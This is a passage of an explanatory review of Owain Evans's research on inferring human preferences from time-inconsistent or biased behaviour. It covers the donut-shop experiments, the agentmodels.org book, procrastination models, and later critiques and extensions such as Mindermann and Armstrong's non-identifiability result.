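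A probability of 0.59 gives odds of only about 1.4 to 1, so this conclusion is weak. It also depends on the prior. Evans and his co-authors report that the probability rises when the prior gives less weight to high noise, so an observer who expects people to be careless would find less support for the café.

### The experiments

Evans and colleagues then asked whether people draw the same conclusions. In the first experiment, 120 participants saw either Alice's or Beth's walk. They knew that the agent had accurate information, and two earlier walks had suggested a preference for the café. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. For Alice, these were temptation, a desire for variety, a preference for donuts and the café being too far away. For Beth, they were avoiding temptation, variety, enjoying a walk and trying the noodle shop. On average, participants rated temptation highest for Alice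 and avoiding temptation highest for Beth.

Participants in this experiment only had to recognise temptation as a good explanation, and the earlier walks suggested it. In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier walks and were not told that the agent was well informed. 31 people wrote their own explanations of Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's, with the noodle shop closed. One participant thought that the donut-eater "did not know there was a closer location". Another wrote that the temptation "was too much to fight".

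The researchers sorted these answers into temptation, false belief, preference and other, and compared them with the model's scores. The same three categories ranked highest for people and the model. Since the fourth was "other", this mostly shows that people seldom gave explanations that the model couldn't represent. False beliefs and preferences now scored above temptation for both people and the model, which is more informative. Temptation scored lower in the model because it explains the walks only if the utilities fall in a narrow range. In the illustration, if the café's utility were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, a Naive agent would set out for the café and then give in to temptation only 22.5% of the time. In the first experiment, the earlier walks had made the narrow range more plausible, and the information about the agent's knowledge had ruled out false beliefs.

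The third experiment tested the three walks on 50 people, and 54% of them inferred a preference for the café. Evans and his co-authors describe this as a majority that agrees with the model's 59%, but a split of 27 to 23 is also what one might expect if everybody had guessed. Their 95% interval of plus or minus 7 points already includes 50%, and it may be mislabelled, because 7 points is what one standard error would be. A simple binomial interval for 50 people would be about twice as wide, from 40% to 68%.

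It is also unclear why the two percentages should match, since the 54% is a share of people and the 59% is a single observer's confidence. If every participant had been 59% confident in the café and had given the more probable answer, all 50 would have chosen it. The result still counts against the idea that nearly everyone equates the most frequent choice with the preferred one, because more than half of the participants didn't.

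### Human judgment as the standard

All three experiments compare the model with other people's opinions. Evans and his co-authors justify this by assuming that people are experts at inferring preferences in simple, familiar everyday situations. That assumption is reasonable for lunch and donuts, and a method whose answers nobody found plausible would be hard to trust. The comparison also suits cognitive science's goal of explaining how people understand one another.

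Agreement with participants' judgments is much weaker evidence that a model can learn what people really want. Alice and Beth are drawings, so they had no real preferences for the participants or the model to identify. People might mistake a change of mood for weakness of will, and a model that matched their judgments would repeat the mistake. The paper concludes that its more realistic models "supported more accurate preference inferences", but the experiments measured only how well the models agreed with participants. Human judgment is also least dependable in the complicated decisions where people would most want help from a machine. The authors' two priorities for further work are finding an alternative to human judgment as the standard and using more realistic settings.

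Even if a study of real people recorded what they planned in the morning, what they ate and whether they regretted it, someone who changed their mind might have learned something in between, such as that the café had a long queue. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, examine formally whether researchers can identify time inconsistency at all when people may receive new information between an early choice and a later one. Alice's observer has the same difficulty, since the smell of fresh donuts at the corner could be a temptation or information about how good they are today.

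## Later work at Oxford, agentmodels.org and the objections

After finishing his thesis in 2015, Evans joined the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research group that studied the long-term future and the risks of new technologies. His CV lists a grant that he and Stuhlmüller held from 2015 to 2018. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety research. Kumar lists the amount as $227,212 and the project's title as "Inferring Human Values: Learning 'Ought', not 'Is'".

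The researchers planned to test their algorithms on real-world data and compare the results with people's own judgments about their preferences. That would have been a better standard than strangers' opinions of Alice and Beth. They also planned to ask whether an AI could learn all human values this way. But the two papers Kumar lists, from the project's first year, both used invented scenarios.

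### Planners who take shortcuts

One of the two was the 2016 paper on false beliefs and time inconsistency. The other, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, a 2015 workshop paper by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, added agents who plan imperfectly because planning is hard. Some use Monte Carlo simulation, imagining a limited number of random futures for each option and averaging the results. Someone who imagines only five futures will miss a one-in-twenty disaster 77% of the time. An observer who assumes this person plans carefully might conclude that they don't mind the risk.

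*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, the online book that followed, describes another kind of agent, the "Reward-myopic" agent, who plans as if time will run out after a few steps. In one example, a person repeatedly chooses between two machines. One always gives chocolate. The other gives either champagne every time or nothing every time. He values champagne at 20 and thinks there is a 30% chance that the second machine gives it. He takes the chocolate and never tries the other machine.

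If he plans well and has two choices, chocolate must be worth at least 9.2 to him, or he would have tried the other machine first. If he has ten choices, it must be worth at least 16.2, because if he found champagne on the first try, he could choose it nine more times. But if he looks only one step ahead, he compares chocolate with 30% of 20, so it only needs to be worth 6, however many choices he has. An observer who wrongly assumes he plans well will therefore overestimate how much he likes chocolate, and by more when he has more choices. Kumar reports that such mistakes can become arbitrarily large in the workshop paper's scenarios.

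The book's "Update-myopic" agent cares about the whole future but expects to stop learning after a few steps. Suppose this agent knows of a restaurant of quality 3. Two more restaurants are a few blocks further on, one of quality 5 and one of quality 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Anyone who walked there could see which one was busy and eat at the better one. The Update-myopic agent doesn't expect to notice, so it values the trip at 2.5 and may choose the restaurant of quality 3 instead.

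### The online book

Evans led the writing of the book, which is free at agentmodels.org. His co-authors were Stuhlmüller, the software engineer John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, then a research assistant. According to Kumar, they had two purposes. They wanted to explain inverse reinforcement learning to people who knew some mathematics and programming but had no background in AI, partly because they had anecdotal evidence that such material drew people into AI safety. They also wanted to give AI researchers a full explanation of their methods, which their short conference papers had no room for. FHI announced that readers could edit and run the code in their browsers.

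The book starts with a single choice, Tom's decision between an Italian and a French restaurant. A meal can be bad (utility −10), good (6) or spectacular (8). The probabilities of these outcomes are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 at the Italian restaurant and 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 at the French one. The authors treat Tom's decision as an inference problem. The program picks a restaurant at random, simulates the result and infers which choice would explain a result that Tom likes.

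The result depends on the exact question. If the program infers which restaurant would explain a spectacular meal, it selects the Italian one with a probability of 0.8. But Tom also wants to avoid bad meals, and his expected utility is 3.2 at the Italian restaurant and 5.3 at the French one. So the program uses softmax choice with α = 1, and Tom chooses the French restaurant with a probability of 0.89.

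Later chapters extend this agent to sequences of choices, then to worlds it can't fully see and to environments whose rules it has to learn. The book then covers how to infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour, and how to model agents with biases. It distinguishes bounds, which are the limits on time and memory that any real agent has, from biases such as time inconsistency, which are errors that people make even on problems a simple computer can solve easily.

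One might argue that a smoker who wants to quit has no bias and smokes because he briefly believes each cigarette is worthwhile. The reply is that something would have to change his belief, and a craving changes what he wants but isn't evidence about the world.

In the chapters on joint inference, the observer estimates an agent's utilities, beliefs, noise, discounting and planning horizon together. The accompanying software library, webppl-agents, contains ready-made agents and environments. Researchers can use it without the book, for example to swap one kind of agent for another and see how the inferences change.

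### Why Alice hasn't written her paper

The book and the later essay by Steinhardt and Evans both use procrastination to show what goes wrong when an observer leaves out a bias. In the essay, Alice (a different Alice from the one in the donut example) has nine days to write a paper. On any day she can work, which lowers her utility by 1, or wait. If she works, she later receives a reward R, which shrinks slightly with each day she has waited. She waits for eight days and writes the paper on the ninth.

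An Alice who planned perfectly would never do this. If R were large enough to justify the work, she would start on day 1, because waiting only reduces the reward, and otherwise she would never start.

A Naive hyperbolic discounter might well do it. Suppose R is 4 and falls by 0.1 with each day of waiting, *k* is 2, and the reward comes one day after the work. On day 1, Alice values working today at −1 + 4/3, or 0.33, and working tomorrow at −1/3 + 3.9/5, or 0.45, so she waits, intending to start tomorrow. The comparison comes out the same way each day until day 9, when she can't put it off any longer. Working is then worth −1 + 3.2/3, or 0.07, and never working is worth 0, so she writes the paper.

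A Sophisticated Alice with the same preferences would finish on day 2. She would foresee that if she didn't, she would put the work off until day 5, and from day 2 that looks worse than starting at once.

Steinhardt and Evans compared two observers who know the cost of the work but not R. One assumes that Alice plans optimally apart from softmax noise. The other also allows for hyperbolic discounting. After Alice has waited six days, the first is very confident that R is below 1, which would mean that she doesn't care enough about the paper to write it, while the second never becomes confident of this.

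The book's version also includes each observer's prediction with two days left. The first gives a probability of only 0.005 that Alice will do the work at the last minute. The second gives only about 0.2, because it still considers it possible that Alice doesn't care, or that she discounts too steeply to work even at the deadline. With *k* at 4 instead of 2, for instance, she would value the reward on day 9 at only 3.2/5, which is less than the cost of the work.

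When Alice finally writes the paper, the first observer has to explain why someone who wanted to finish waited eight days. The observer can explain the delay only by extreme noise, which makes the whole record nearly useless as evidence. The observer's estimate of R returns to roughly where it was before day 1.

### Other ways to misread behaviour

Procrastination is one case of model misspecification, in which the true process is not among those the observer considers. Adding discounting to the model fixes this case, but Steinhardt and Evans warn that the observer can also be wrong about the agent's actions, information and long-term plans.

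An observer who wrongly thinks that someone could have taken a certain action will mistake their not taking it for a strong preference against it. In video or text, it can also be unclear what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a pilot who is attacked and hits back by reflex. If software labels the blow as an action, the label rests on an assumption about how the blow relates to the pilot's values, and the video isn't enough to tell whether that assumption is right.

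An observer can also misread someone by overlooking what that person doesn't know. Beth, for example, may have been walking to a noodle shop that she wrongly thought was open. The person may also know more than the observer, which can make a sensible plan look foolish.

Long-term plans are hard to infer from website data because they show up only in long records of one person, and websites hold short records of many people. Steinhardt and Evans compare this to election polls that question different people each time. If a candidate gains 2 points, you can't tell whether 2% of voters switched to her or 6% switched to her and 4% switched away. The few companies that follow individuals for years mostly see what they do online. They might record a student reading course notes every night but miss the exam and the job that the reading was for.

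Plans also create a subtler problem, as in the essay's example of the person with 99 days of boring work. A model that includes this person's goal could predict all 100 days, but if it is slightly wrong about how the goal works, it might miss two. A model in which the person simply enjoys boredom misses only one, so anyone choosing between the models by accuracy would conclude that the person enjoys boredom. The mistake would show up only in new circumstances, such as when a shortcut to the goal appears and the person takes it.

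A natural reply is that the details of people's behaviour would reveal their true goal. For instance, someone studying for an exam reads the chapters that will be on it. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable, but point out that linguists expected language models built on grammatical structure to predict text best, and simpler models that treated a sentence as a string of words did better.

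The essay's hardest case is Bob, who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects or thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking therefore predicts his behaviour well even in new circumstances. Steinhardt and Evans think the theory may still be false, and that standard IRL would not detect this even with unlimited data on what Bob would do in other situations. People who judge that Bob is addicted rely on their experience of addiction as well as his behaviour.

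### Can behaviour separate preferences from irrationality?

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this worry into a mathematical argument. They did the work at FHI and thank Evans in the acknowledgements. They model a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases, and turns any reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*), and has to infer both *R* and *p* from it.

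They make this as easy as possible by supposing that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, many pairs fit perfectly. Four of the pairs that fit a smoker who wishes to quit are:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Gives in to temptation | Quitting is better than smoking |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else |
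| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Does what she actually does, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything |

Only the first is a sensible description of her, but all four predict every cigarette.

Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any program that describes a pair can also generate the person's behaviour, by running the planner on the reward function. With a few more lines, the program can describe the fourth pair in the table, by fixing that behaviour as the planner's only output and setting every reward to zero. So the fourth pair is never much more complex than the true one. Real goals explain a lot of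 behaviour compactly, but this doesn't favour the true pair, because the fourth pair can reuse the same explanation without treating any of it as what the person wants.

A similar change reverses the inferred preferences. If the planner and reward function in the first row fit the person's behavior, so do a planner that does the opposite and a reward function with every sign flipped. Each flip takes only a few characters, so simplicity can't distinguish what someone wants from the opposite.

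These results hold for any programming language in which such operations are short. The authors concede that someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair had a one-character name, but that would build the answer into the language. They also conjecture, with an argument but no proof, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify, among other things, how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. The practical problem remains even if this conjecture is false, because when the smoker's preferences and their opposite are tied, simplicity doesn't help anyone decide whether to offer her a cigarette.

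The fruit example from the start shows the problem. The observer assumed that the colleague's α was 1. An α of −1 would make her more likely to take the fruit she likes less. If both values were equally likely, she would be just as likely to take an apple if she preferred bananas and had an α of −1 as if she preferred apples and had an α of 1. The probability that she prefers apples would therefore stay at 0.5, however many apples she took.

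Evans's models avoid this by never considering negative values of α. They also include only a short list of biases, each with a definite form. Under those assumptions a person's choices are evidence about their preferences. Mindermann and Armstrong's argument doesn't undermine the calculations, but it does rule out starting with no assumptions about rationality and learning them from behaviour. They call what the observer must add "normative assumptions" and compare the problem to David Hume's point that no set of facts about what is the case implies what ought to be, which bears on Evans's grant because its title gave learning the "ought" as the aim.

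People often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share normative assumptions which they didn't learn from observation alone. The experiments with Alice and Beth can therefore also serve as evidence about what those assumptions are. But Mindermann and Armstrong also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. A model fitted to one group's judgments would inherit that group's assumptions.

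*Toy model of preference bias and extra information* illustrates the same problem with an auction. A bidder values one kind of chocolate at €40 and another at €30, but is also prone to anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people are willing to pay. Hearing a large number adds €5 to each bid. The bids alone can't show whether the extra €5 is a mistake or whether the bidder really values chocolate more after hearing large numbers. Most people would readily call it a mistake, and that judgment is extra information that the bids don't contain.

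There is also no one obvious place in a model to put such judgments. *What are biases anyway* argues that the word "bias" covers several different kinds of mathematical object. For example, impatience changes how Evans's agents weigh rewards, and naivety changes what they predict about themselves.

An observer who considers too few biases will misread Alice, as in the procrastination example, but by this argument an observer who considers every possible bias can't learn anything about her preferences. Later researchers have mostly worked between these two extremes.

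### Later work on biased agents

Hyperbolic discounting, the bias at the centre of Evans's models, may have another explanation. In *Myopia and Discounting*, the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson (2017) describe people who are perfectly patient but get only a noisy impression of a future reward's value when they imagine it. They sensibly adjust that impression towards the value they expected beforehand. If the expected value is zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay *d*, the best estimate is on average the true value multiplied by 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* is the variance of the noise per unit of delay divided by the variance of the rewards. This is exactly hyperbolic discounting, so with *k* at 1 such a person would on average make the same switch from $80 to $70 as the impatient agent in Evans's slides.

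The difference matters for anyone trying to help Alice. Her earlier plan is the better guide to what she wants if she gave in to temptation at the donut shop, but her later choice is the better guide if she saw the donut's value more clearly from the door. Commitment could help distinguish the two explanations, because Gabaix and Laibson's agents don't want to restrict their future choices. Beth's detour around the donut shop would therefore be evidence of impatience, unless she took that route to get noodles.

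Another approach is to learn the biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, trained a neural network to imitate an agent's planner and then used it to infer rewards. This still requires assumptions, as Mindermann and Armstrong's argument implies. In one version the network learned from tasks whose rewards it was given, and in another it started close to softmax choice. Mindermann and Armstrong, who cite an early draft, call it a "promising first try". Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network was only an approximate planner, and the errors this introduced outweighed the benefit. Shah and colleagues recommend combining learning with what psychologists know about human biases.

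Knowing the bias may not be enough either. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2024) study identifiability, which is whether any amount of data could single out one answer. The noiseless walker who set out for the café and gave in to the donut is a simple example, since watching the same walk again and again wouldn't narrow the range of possible values for the café. That uncertainty is harmless, because the café is better than the donut throughout the range. Skalse and Abate prove that for hyperbolic discounters the uncertainty often matters. Different reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour can imply different best actions, so IRL alone can't determine how to act on the agent's behalf.

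Language models might supply the background knowledge that Bob's observers rely on, because they learn from a vast amount of writing about temptation, regret and addiction. But Liu, Geng and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2025) that models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, predicted that people would follow expected value more closely than they do. When the models inferred preferences from people's choices, their conclusions correlated highly with those of human participants, who also tend to assume that others are rational. As with the 2016 experiments, this agreement did not show that the inferences were correct.

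Evans turned to studying the judgments people make after careful thought. In 2018 he, Stuhlmüller and colleagues published 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people to test whether quick answers could help predict slow ones, though they warned that the dataset had serious limitations. He has since worked mainly on language models. *TruthfulQA* (2021), part of that work, tests whether the models repeat common human misconceptions.
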